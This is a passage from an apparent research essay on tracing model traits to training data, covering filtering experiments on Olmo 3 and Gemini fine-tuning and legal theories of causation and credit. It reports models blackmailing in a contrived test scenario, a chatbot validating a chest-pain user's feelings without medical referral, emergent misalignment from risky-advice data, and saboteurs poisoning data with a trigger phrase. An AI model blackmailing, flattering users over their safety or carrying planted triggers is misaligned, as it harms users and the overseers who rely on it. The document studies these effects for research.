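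The ranking also correctly predicted which way removing examples would change misalignment. Removing the top-ranked fifth of the data lowered misalignment from about 45% to 40%, and the drop was nearly the same when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant. The scores identified examples that mattered more than others, but the remaining examples were enough to keep about eight ninths of the misalignment.

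The weighted example doesn't fully fit these data. In that example, removing documents can never strengthen the trait, but removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the career advice did strengthen it. Paulo and colleagues also note that their scores can't reveal interactions between examples.

### Checking a ranking by retraining

A ranking that has passed tests like these is good evidence about where to look first. It also supports the prediction that removing the top group will weaken the trait more than removing a random group of the same size. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. These estimates are even weaker evidence that a trait depends on the top group, or that the top group alone would produce it.

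Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They trained a model on 5,000 artificial tasks to make predictions from tables of data, then retrained it from scratch without some of the tasks, keeping the number of training steps the same. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the highest-scoring 5% of the tasks lowered performance by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a random 5%. Removing the highest-scoring 10% lowered it by only 0.012. The ranking had found tasks that mattered, but no one could have predicted from the scores that the effect would level off.

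The study also recorded how each task was made, which made it possible to separate a task's origin from its effect. One attribution method was better than another at finding tasks that contained a misleading shortcut, but removing the tasks it picked had less effect than removing the other method's picks. A document can have the content we would expect to cause a behaviour and still contribute little to it.

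Checking scores one document at a time is rarely practical. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on 50 training sequences with a small version of GPT-2, and it required 2,550 training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the effects of single removals are real but tiny, and visible only over a very large number of runs. In the weighted example, suppose the trait rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. To measure the effect of removing one strong document with a standard error half the size of that effect, the developer would need about 2,100 runs with the document and as many without it. To measure the effect of removing all twenty together with the same relative precision, three runs with them and three without would be enough.

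She can learn most of what the ranking leaves out by testing the top group in two ways, with an ordinary group of the same size as a control. For the weighted example, the results would be:

| Twenty documents | Trait rate without them | Trait rate from them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| Weak | 98.2% | 0.3% |

The second column shows that the trait hardly depends on the strong documents, and the third shows that those documents are unusually potent. The 96.4% comes from training on all the other documents, so it also shows that the rest of the data is enough to produce nearly all of the trait.

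To find out how widely the trait is spread across the documents, she can then remove more and more of them, starting from the top of the ranking. The rate would be 96.3% without the top 1% of documents, 95.0% without the top 10%, 81.1% without the top half and 48.7% without the top 80%. If the trait had depended on the twenty strong documents, the rate would have fallen sharply when she removed the top 1%.

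## Experiments in which filtering failed to remove a trait

When researchers have removed the top-ranked documents from real training sets and retrained, the trait has often barely changed. In an early example, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, 2023) looked for the training images that taught an image classifier two visual concepts. The concepts were "snake" and a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

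To check whether the network had learned a concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an image shows the concept. They ranked the training images by their influence on the probe's predictions, removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and retrained the network. New probes were just as accurate as the original ones for both concepts. The training set was a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 images, and only about 2,200 of them showed snakes.

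Konz and colleagues concluded that a network learns a concept from a broad range of examples rather than a few special ones. Influence scores were similar for most images that showed a concept, which fits this conclusion. But the test could have missed a real change. The researchers trained the new probes on the original concept images, including those of snakes, so the network only needed features that distinguish snakes from other things, which it may have learned from lizards or ropes. For the boundary concept, they measured accuracy on only 20 images, so they could not have detected a change smaller than five percentage points.

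### Seven habits of Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee ran a much broader test on a language model, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda as supervisors. They picked seven behaviours that were stronger in Olmo 3 after SFT than before it:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
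- leaning towards answers that suit the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Full SFT takes too much compute to repeat for every removal, so Rosser and Lee used a shortened version. They sampled 1% of the SFT data, about 25,000 documents, keeping the same balance of categories, and used it to train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model. The result was recognisably an assistant, but a weak one, with only 49% of its answers usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the published SFT model.

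For each behaviour, they ranked the 25,000 documents in several ways:

- The EK-FAC influence score estimates a document's effect on the behaviour from gradients.
- An activation score compares how SFT changed the model's internal activity on the document with how it changed that activity on prompts that elicit the behaviour.
- A probe learns to tell apart synthetic answers that strongly show or strongly lack the behaviour, and then scores the model's internal activity on the document.
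- A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the document and grades it against the behaviour's rubric.

They removed the top 10% of each ranking, retrained from the mid-trained model and repeated the tests. They then did the same with the top 25%. To control for the shorter training, they removed the same number of documents at random.

Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. For the other six, removing the top 10% generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, and removing the top 25% added little. One model cited ethical frameworks much less after Rosser and Lee removed the probe's top documents, but probably only because the training had failed to turn it into an assistant. It scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too.

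For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed more and more documents in the order the judge ranked them. The habit weakened as the data shrank, but no faster than when they removed documents at random, so the judge's choice of documents made no difference.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Of the 25,000 documents, only about 300 (1.2%) contain the word "feeling", and 50 (about 0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after Rosser and Lee had removed 2,500 documents. A developer who blamed this habit on a small batch of counselling transcripts, and used one of these rankings to find and delete them, would not have made it less frequent.

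Altering the documents didn't remove the trait either. Rosser and Lee stripped every bold mark from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This finding is less secure than the others. A quick, informal replication stripped the marks from a different part of the data and did reduce the bold text. In that replication, the mid-trained model also used bold text far more often than Rosser and Lee had measured, though the test questions may have differed.

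These experiments could easily have missed small effects. With 100 test prompts, the difference between two models' rates has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points, before counting the variation between training runs. The shortened SFT may also have influenced the outcome, because training a small adapter on 1% of the data gives a model little opportunity to learn anything new and so probably favours habits it already had. Full SFT, with about 100 times as many documents, might teach a habit in a way that filtering could prevent, or it might supply even more sources of the habit.

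### Training on one kind of document

Rosser and Lee also ran a sufficiency test. They trained one copy of the mid-trained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models developed six of the seven behaviours to some extent, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides.

The coding and reasoning problems share no documents. If each set on its own produces the liberal lean in the mid-trained model, the SFT data are redundant for that trait in the sense defined earlier. A developer could then delete every political document from the SFT data, or even everything except the coding problems, and still get a model that leans liberal.

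Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker in these two models, and refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee therefore took the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding problems. Refusal returned, at a higher level than in the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. The ranked documents are sufficient for refusal when mixed with coding problems, and removing some of them weakens it. Refusal is the only one of the seven behaviours that comes from an identifiable part of the data, as a developer would hope.

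### A control with a known source

The failures would mean little if the rankings were useless, so Rosser and Lee tested the rankings on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the chats alone did not. They then used each method to remove 6,000 documents, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to eight general questions, with 100 answers to each.

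| Method of removal | Harmful documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Activation score | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| EK-FAC influence score | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge found 97% of the harmful documents, and the 163 it missed caused no measurable misalignment. The probe also worked well. This is consistent with *Concept Influence*, where removing the highest-ranked examples from a dataset that was half harmful weakened a trait.

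For every method except EK-FAC, the misalignment rate falls steadily as fewer harmful documents are left in the data. EK-FAC left 1,751, which on that pattern should have given a rate of about 5%, but the rate was 12.15%. That is hardly distinguishable from the result of random removal, because the difference of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.7. EK-FAC may have left the most potent harmful documents in place, or removed the chats that did most to counteract them. The result may also be due to chance, since the rate can vary from one training run to the next. Whatever the reason, counting the harmful documents a filter catches isn't enough to predict how the retrained model will behave.

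The control was much easier than the real task because half of the data were harmful, all of the harmful documents were about money, and a reader could see what was wrong with them. The experiment shows that a judge can find an obvious source that makes up half of the data, but not that the same judge can find 50 relevant documents among 25,000, or that such a source exists for the seven habits.

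### Exchanging a teacher's answers

The answers in SFT data usually come from a teacher model, and the student may pick up the teacher's traits along with its skills. Engels and Nanda used this to study why filtering failed in Gemini, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by the same team, supports their focus on SFT. It compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only gone through pretraining and SFT, and the two scored much the same on safety tests. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

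The later study measured three traits:

- Date confusion is the share of answers in which the model doubts that it is really 2026. The 800 test prompts ask for summaries of documents dated that year.
- Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario.
- Negative emotion is the intensity of distress, from 0 to 10, that the model expresses when the user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

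The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was the answers already in the data, which came from two open reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each generated one of the other three. The researchers then trained the pretrained version of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini's answers, but not on answers from the Olmo data, Kimi or GLM. The prompts and the starting model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the answers. The choice of teacher made little difference to negative emotion, but it was lower with the Olmo prompts than with Gemini's own SFT data.

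Next, the researchers tried to find out which of Gemini's answers mattered. They guessed at several subsets and, for each one, either exchanged Gemini's answers for those in the Olmo data or dropped the prompts altogether. They also did the reverse, putting Gemini's answers to a few prompts into data that otherwise came from Olmo. For date confusion, the important subset was the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date:

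| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | high |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | low |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | low |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | high |

Blackmail followed much the same pattern with the 540 prompts for which either answer involved roleplay. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that a student that learns to roleplay from it will therefore also blackmail.

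### Necessary compared with what?

Google DeepMind calls these subsets both sufficient and necessary. The date subset is sufficient in a mixture, because Gemini's answers to the 734 date prompts produce date confusion even when all the other answers come from the Olmo data. It is necessary only in the sense that the trait disappears when Olmo's answers replace Gemini's. If Gemini's answers are removed and not replaced, the trait remains, so the subset fails the removal test defined earlier.

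Dropping Gemini's answers without replacing them had almost no effect, so the remaining data still produced date confusion. Replacing them with Olmo's answers eliminated it, and nearly all of that effect came from the new answers suppressing the trait.

The table also shows that date confusion has two sources. Gemini's answers to the date prompts cause it when mixed with Olmo's answers. Gemini's answers to the other 9,266 prompts cause it by themselves, but not when Olmo's answers to the date prompts are present. A few hundred documents on the subject seem to outweigh thousands of others, whether the few hundred cause the confusion or prevent it. The others determine what the model does only when nothing in the SFT data addresses the subject directly.

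Blackmail seems to have more sources than date confusion. In random mixtures of the two sets of answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, whereas blackmail needed fewer of Gemini's answers and varied more from one mixture to the next. Almost every subset of Gemini's answers tested affected the blackmail rate. Even the answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the data, raised it. The date prompts were the only subset that affected date confusion more than its size would suggest.

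Olmo 3 almost never notices the opportunity for blackmail, so its data might reduce blackmail by making the student less likely to notice it too. That can explain only part of the result, because the student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity just slightly less often and was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

The same contrast between dropping and replacing answers appears in open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in about 5% of runs at first, and in 26% after training on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4. Dropping the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a small Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. Two smaller student models hardly picked up the blackmail, though one was too weak to follow the scenario properly.

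### Four explanations

Redundancy within the SFT data has the most direct support. The coding-only and reasoning-only runs show it for several of Olmo 3's habits, and the exchange experiment shows it for date confusion in Gemini. It would also explain why the both-sides habit weakened at the same rate whether Rosser and Lee removed the documents the judge chose or random ones. It doesn't explain how coding problems could teach a model to lean liberal. The answers might carry faint traces of the teacher's politics, as in subliminal learning. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, which usually prevents subliminal learning, and the traits passed between them anyway.

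Another possibility is that SFT elicits a persona the model learned earlier. During mid-training, Olmo 3 has already trained on many examples of assistants at work, and these assistants may lean liberal and present both sides. Any training that makes the model act as an assistant would then bring out these traits too, even if the data consist only of coding problems.

This explanation is compatible with redundancy in the SFT data. If any assistant-like data will bring out the persona, many separate sets of SFT documents will each produce the habit. The disagreement is about where the habit's content came from. On the elicitation view, the coding problems produce the liberal lean only because an earlier stage had already taught it.

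Rosser and Lee tested this in two ways. First, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", as the model often does itself when it acts as an assistant. This moved all seven scores except refusal towards those of the SFT model, and closed the gap completely for some habits. Second, they took answers in which the published SFT model showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model went on to show most of the habits too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which Rosser and Lee think SFT did teach.

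So elicitation is a good explanation for the liberal lean and the both-sides habit, but probably not for the habit of saying "your feelings are valid". That habit seems to have first appeared in SFT, and filtering still didn't remove it.

For Gemini, the evidence on elicitation is mixed. Pretraining alone can't have determined date confusion and blackmail, because both depended on the teacher. The teacher's answers might still have selected one of several personas from pretraining. But if they had selected a single "Gemini" persona, we would expect all three traits to rise and fall together, and negative emotion did not follow the other two. Negative emotion may come more from pretraining, since the Gemini model trained on Olmo's SFT data showed clearly more of it than the Olmo model.

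The rankings may also have missed the right documents. The control with financial advice makes this less likely for the judge and the probe, though not for EK-FAC. For habits that the coding problems produce at full strength, ranking quality hardly matters, because even a perfect ranking of the political documents would leave the coding problems in the data.

A poor ranking is a more plausible explanation for the result on validating feelings, a trait that was weaker after training on coding problems alone. The judge was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference or avoiding disagreement, which may be poor clues to which documents teach a model to comfort people. The relevant documents may also show no recognizable sign of the trait. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a teacher model with special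 instructions passed a sentiment on to models from other families through an ordinary instruction dataset, even when researchers paraphrased the whole dataset.

Finally, the student may generalise from milder examples that the filter keeps. A filter that removes every answer openly doubting the date may keep hundreds in which the teacher is only slightly wary of it. Google DeepMind describes related behaviour as leaking in when the clear examples are gone, but leaves open whether the cause is milder examples or a persona.

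Results from open models suggest that mild examples are not the whole explanation. A Qwen model trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3 picked up some of Gemma's tendency to express distress. After a filter had removed 1,011 answers with any sign of negative emotion, the model's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10. A stricter filter removed almost twice as many answers, and nearly all the extra ones were mild, but the score fell only to 0.63, which is within the variation between training runs. A small Llama model trained on Qwen's answers learned to deny facts that the Chinese government disputes, although only four of the 20,000 answers touched on such subjects. After a filter had removed those four, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training on Qwen's answers. Any milder examples responsible for this must have been too mild for the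 filter to recognise.

These explanations probably apply to different habits. Elicitation fits Olmo 3's liberal lean well. Gemini's date confusion clearly involves redundancy, but its origin is unclear. "Your feelings are valid" remains unexplained, though poor rankings and mild examples are both plausible explanations.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would remove a habit's likely sources from every stage of training, not just SFT. If the model learned the habit at an earlier stage, filtering both mid-training and SFT should weaken it much more than filtering SFT alone. If the habit persists, the remaining possible sources are pretraining, documents the filter can't recognise, or a very large number of weak sources.

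Rosser and Lee did a rough version of this by applying their SFT to a model that had skipped mid-training. Before SFT, that model was almost never a usable assistant, and only 0.6% of its answers passed. After longer training, it showed mostly the same habits. They then repeated the removal test for two of these habits. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings when they removed the top 10%. Training only on narrow data also reproduced the habits less fully. Both results suggest that the habits had come partly from mid-training.

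But the comparison is hard to interpret, because skipping mid-training removes both the documents about feelings and most of what prepares the model to be an assistant. Rosser and Lee note that models with lower scores for a habit were often worse assistants too. A cleaner experiment would keep mid-training, remove only the documents that a filter links to the habit, and compare the result with a control that removes the same amount of data at random. This takes much more compute than repeating a shortened SFT, but O'Brien and colleagues' work on dangerous biology shows that a research group can do it.

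Cheaper runs could settle narrower questions:

| Run | If the habit disappears | If the habit remains |
|---|---|---|
| Train on coding problems alone, with answers from a teacher that lacks the habit | The original coding answers carried it | The starting model already had it |
| Delete all 300 or so SFT documents that contain the word "feeling" | The rankings had missed the right documents | Other documents or an earlier stage also supply it |
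| Delete mild examples of the habit along with the clear ones | Mild examples had been filling the gap | Documents without visible signs of it are enough |
| Hide 50 examples of an invented habit in the SFT data, then remove each ranking's top 10% | The ranking can find a small source | The ranking is too weak for this task |

The invented habit would make a much harder control than the financial advice, because its source would be about as rare as the phrase "your feelings are valid". The researchers would first need to confirm that the 50 examples are enough to produce the habit and that it doesn't appear without them.

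## Which sense matters for credit and blame

Suppose the chatbot tells a user with chest pain that her feelings are valid and never suggests seeing a doctor. Counsellors and forum users wrote the documents the habit came from, a compiler collected them into a dataset, and a developer trained a model on it and released the model. If a teacher model wrote the answers in the fine-tuning data, the teacher model's developer contributed too.

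People who ask where the habit came from may want to know who deserves credit or payment, who was at fault, or who could have prevented the harm. The counsellors may deserve payment without being at fault. The compiler may be at fault for ignoring a warning that the counselling service never referred anyone to a doctor. The developer could have found the habit by testing the model before release, even without knowing its source.

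Some claims don't depend on causation. The *Yale Law Journal* essay *ARTificial* distinguishes creators' rights to consent, attribution and compensation. An author who refused permission has the same complaint whether or not her text changed the model, and a developer who agreed to pay for access owes the fee either way. But dividing a model's earnings by contribution, or blaming someone for a harm, requires a judgment about causation, and the result can depend on whether that judgment is about dependence, sufficiency or redundancy.

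### When each cause would have been enough

American courts normally begin with the removal test, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Conduct can pass this test even if the harm had other causes too.

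The test fails when each cause was enough on its own, as the example of the two fires showed. The standard American case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), which Kohn (2022) describes in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with a fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The court still treated the railway as a cause. Section 27 of the Restatement states the general rule that if each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause.

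This rule remains an exception. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts considers the but-for test appropriate in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

Applying these rules to training documents is an analogy, not established law. Suppose two saboteurs independently choose the same trigger phrase, and each plants about 250 documents, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Removing either saboteur's documents would change nothing, so neither saboteur is a cause under the but-for test, but both are under section 27. Section 27 fits these two large batches better than it fits a case with thousands of authors, where no one author's documents would be enough alone. That case needs something like the NESS test.

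Sebok (2024) explains in *Damages* that establishing that someone is a cause doesn't settle what they owe. In a 2022 draft, the American Law Institute took no position on damages where one of two simultaneous causes was wrongful and the other innocent. In such cases, the principle that wrongdoers should repair the consequences of their wrongs conflicts with the principle that they shouldn't have to pay for a loss that nature would have caused anyway. Kohn warns against excusing the wrongdoer, because a nursing home that negligently failed to give its staff protective equipment could then escape liability if a blameless resident had exposed the victim to the same virus.

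This unsettled case would probably come up often with training data, because most of the other documents are innocent. Suppose a saboteur plants transcripts that teach the chatbot to reassure people who need a doctor, and ordinary forum posts would have taught it the same thing. By analogy with section 27, the saboteur is a cause of the harm, but it isn't clear how much he should pay.

The draft has firmer rules for causes that come one after the other. If a natural event would later have produced the same loss, the wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to that event. If the later cause is another wrong, the first wrongdoer remains liable for the whole loss. Sebok sees no justification for the difference. In his example, a careless cyclist disables a basketball player who has a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice would have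 disabled the player anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if the later cause had been a natural event.

### When nobody can prove the source

Sometimes only one source caused the harm, but the victim can't prove which. Under section 28 of the Restatement, if she sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed her to the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, the burden of proof shifts to the defendants. Kohn notes that this rule doesn't help with multiple sufficient causes, because courts reserve it for cases where only one party can be the cause.

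In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court went further. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and Sindell could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

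Suppliers of training data could likewise each pay in proportion to their share of the documents that teach a harmful habit, but that share would not mean what market share meant in Sindell. Sindell's mother took pills made by a particular company, and market share estimates the chance that a given company made them. With redundant documents, there may be no fact about which supplier was responsible, because several suppliers' documents may each have been enough.

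Unlike identical pills, documents also differ greatly in strength. In the weighted example, the twenty strong documents make up 0.1% of the documents but a sixth of the total weight. Their supplier would therefore owe 0.1% of the damages if they were divided by document count, or about 17% if they were divided by weight.

Courts also accept statistical evidence. According to the Restatement's draft commentary, they have generally let a jury decide whether a substance caused a particular plaintiff's disease if exposure more than doubles the disease's rate. In Pearl's terms, the probability of necessity is then above one half, since (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ > 1/2 exactly when p₁ > 2p₀. The doubling rule has the same weakness as the removal test. If forum posts already produce the habit in 90% of training runs, adding the transcripts can't double the rate, however potent they are.

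### The argument over attribution decay

Dai and Gifford found that removing any one image or artist from the training data often leaves a generated picture almost unchanged, which has brought these problems into copyright law. They argue that this seems to refute "access", one of the things an artist must show to prove copying. In MIT's account of the study, Gifford says the finding raises questions about how authors get paid and about fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of protected works without permission. In the same account, the law professor James Grimmelmann says that reliable attribution would distinguish copying from coincidence but will probably fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

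The argument about access is weak. Access ordinarily means having had the opportunity to copy a work, and a developer who put a painting in the training data clearly had that opportunity. Dai and Gifford's result is about whether the painting made a difference, which is a separate question.

Another of their results is a better reason to worry about evidence. They matched each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image or its creator's work, and generated the picture again. If the new picture still had the same closest match, they counted that as evidence of a false match. After adjusting for chance, they found that false matches became more common as the training set grew, which makes side-by-side comparison less reliable as proof of dependence. But a match that is false by this standard could still be one of several sufficient sources.

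Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reported that such proof is now impossible, which is a much stronger claim than a study of single removals can support. Paul Melcher, who works in image licensing, makes a more careful criticism in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. He points out that removing a file doesn't remove the work, which may remain in reproductions, crops and descriptions.

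Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai about removing all of David Hockney's art from a dataset. Dai replied that a model might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of it, such as parodies, remained. The generated picture may therefore depend on Hockney having painted *A Bigger Splash*, since there would otherwise be no parodies, even if it doesn't depend on his own work being in the dataset. Whether the picture depends on his having made the painting seems more relevant to whether he deserves credit. For the same reason, a counsellor whose phrase thousands of people repeated could deserve credit for a chatbot's habit even if the developer never used her transcripts.

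Dai also accepts that the model depends on artists collectively, and told Yavuz that it would not exist if every artist withdrew their work. He finds it ironic that, if training on people's data counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could generate pictures repeatedly and keep only those that would change little if any single item were removed from the training data. Gifford thinks the industry is obliged to do this, while Melcher objects that it lets companies use scale as a legal defense. Whether it protects artists depends on what the company removes at a time. If a photograph occurs 50 times in the data and the company removes one file at a time, a near copy of the photograph could be kept, because the other 49 files would still produce it. Dai and Gifford also suggest that removing duplicates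 from the data might make outputs easier to attribute.

Other legal arguments don't require anyone to trace a picture to its source. Yavuz writes that even if no one can attribute an output, the company may still be liable for how it trained the model. Melcher recommends arguing that generated work floods the market and lowers the price of human work, which is an effect of the model as a whole. American judges disagree about this argument. In June 2025, Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but two days later Judge Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta* that it would often decide such cases. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument.

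### A definition of when to give credit

*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that creators who don't credit an earlier work should be able to produce their own without knowledge of it. The paper quotes a US Supreme Court opinion that if two poets write identical poems without knowing of each other, both poems are original.

Their definition, counterfactual credit attribution (CCA), applies to an algorithm M that takes a dataset S and returns some content and a list of credited works. For each work i in S, either M always credits i, or these two distributions must be close:

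- the outputs of M(S) in cases where M doesn't credit i
- the outputs of M(S without i).

Two distributions P and Q are close if P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ for every event E, and the same holds with P and Q swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no event can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one than under the other. Differential privacy applies this measure of closeness to every document, whereas CCA exempts the credited ones.

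The support vector machine, for example, satisfies the exact version, with ε and δ both zero. It separates two classes of points with the widest possible margin, so only certain points at the edge of the margin determine the boundary. Crediting those points is enough, because removing any other point leaves the boundary unchanged. Livni and colleagues also proved that exact CCA is possible for a broad class of classification problems, with the number of credited examples growing only logarithmically with the dataset's size.

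Suppose that works A and B would each be enough to produce some content, and that M is an exact algorithm with no randomness. If B is the only work in the data, M must credit it, because the content would disappear without it. If both works are present and M doesn't credit A, M's output must be the same as it would be with B alone, which includes the credit to B. By the same reasoning, M must credit A if it doesn't credit B. M must therefore credit at least one of them but may omit the other, and the definition doesn't determine which. If the definition compared only the content and not the list of credits, M could omit both, as an ordinary removal test would allow.

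The same reasoning applies to larger datasets. We can delete the uncredited works one at a time without changing the output until only the credited ones are left, so the credited works are sufficient by themselves. If any 50 of 1,000 transcripts would teach a habit, M can credit 50 of them and leave the other 950 uncredited, even though they are just as good.

Whether this is fair depends on the purpose of giving credit. Authors Alliance (2026) values attribution because it lets people scrutinise research. One sufficient set of sources may be enough for that, but not for the 950 authors who get no credit.

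The approximate version can leave out every contributor. In the earlier case, 1,000 documents contribute equally to raising the share of validating answers from 10% to 80%. Adding any one document makes a validating answer at most 0.7% more likely than it was before. With ε = 0.007, M can satisfy the definition without crediting any of the documents, although together they make the answer eight times as likely.

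### Two barriers

Applied to training, CCA gives credit for the model as a whole. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, want credit for individual answers, so they apply it to documents that a finished model consults while answering, such as those in a searchable database. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) notes that attribution raises different problems at different stages. Applying CCA to training suits traits better, because a trait belongs to the whole model, but Cohen and Zhang's results still cast doubt on the definition of CCA.

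Their first result is that a language model can credit documents correctly for every token and still fail for the whole text. In their example, a model writes two tokens and has access to one document, s:

| First token | Second token without s | Second token with s |
|---|---|---|
| "a", with probability p | always "b" | half the time "b" without credit, half the time "a" with credit to s |
| "b", with probability 1 − p | always "a" | always "a", with credit to s |

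Each step satisfies the exact definition. But whenever the model with s gives no credit, its whole text is "ab", while the model without s writes "ab" only with probability p, for example 1%.

The second result is about adding credits to an existing model without changing the distribution of its text. If an algorithm can only query the model and keeps credits close to the minimum, the number of queries it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the text. In the proof, the document affects only the last step of one secret sequence out of 2^ℓ, so finding its effect is like guessing a password.

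For texts of about twenty tokens, that document changes the overall distribution by less than one part in a million. But the exponential result assumes δ = 0, so even the rarest text counts. The document makes one rare text less likely, and the model can restore that text's share of the uncredited outputs only by crediting the document on many other texts that the document didn't affect. Cohen and Zhang therefore question whether CCA is the right definition. They leave open whether allowing a positive δ would solve both problems, and their proof doesn't rule out efficient methods that can inspect the model's internals.

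### Excusing everyone or naming everyone

The best argument for a removal standard is that people should answer for the difference they make. If a chatbot would have been the same without a counsellor's transcript, it seems odd to blame her for its answers. A developer also has little reason to pay much for a document it can easily replace. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) examines the related question of how other ways of obtaining the same result should affect credit for the one actually used.

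But this standard can excuse every contributor to a shared pool, even when the result depends entirely on the pool. It also makes a person's contribution depend on whether she acts with others. If a counsellor withdraws one of many interchangeable transcripts, the model keeps the habit, but it loses the habit if enough counsellors withdraw theirs together. An association could therefore demand payment for documents that are worth nothing individually. The two saboteurs are a more serious problem, since each could escape blame by pointing to the other's wrongdoing.

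A redundancy standard recognises all of these contributors but gives each a tiny share. Digital Scholarship's excerpt from *ARTificial* (2025) uses the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *ARTificial* doubts that anyone could trace how much a single work contributed to a given output. Dividing $1 billion equally among the images would pay about 17 cents for each.

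A small share isn't evidence that someone contributed nothing, and an association that collects payments for many authors could make a small share worth having. When a model causes harm, a tiny share of the blame may be appropriate for innocent contributors. For example, a forum user who once comforted a stranger is hardly to blame for what a chatbot said to someone with chest pain.

Tiny shares are much less appropriate for wrongdoers. If ten saboteurs each plant enough documents to corrupt a model, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/10, while a saboteur who acts alone gets 1. Each did the same thing with the same intention, so the number of others shouldn't make any of them much less blameworthy. Blame doesn't have to be divided among contributors the way a fixed payment does. So it seems better to use redundancy to decide who is a cause, and then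 to judge each of those people by their own conduct.

### The developer's choice

Assigning credit or blame to the developer may seem to avoid the problem, because the developer chose the whole dataset. If the starting model lacks the trait, the trait depends on the data as a whole, even if it depends on no single document.

However, the but-for test requires the harm to depend on the wrongful part of the developer's conduct. The relevant comparison is usually with a developer who took reasonable care, not with one who trained no model. If careful selection would have produced the same trait, the careless selection made no difference. This is another case of redundancy, but among the datasets the developer might have chosen.

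A developer blamed for Olmo 3's liberal lean could fairly say that deleting political documents from the fine-tuning data would not have helped. A developer blamed for Gemini's date confusion could not defend its choice of answers this way, because replacing a few hundred of them removed the trait. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also say that it didn't choose the data from earlier stages.

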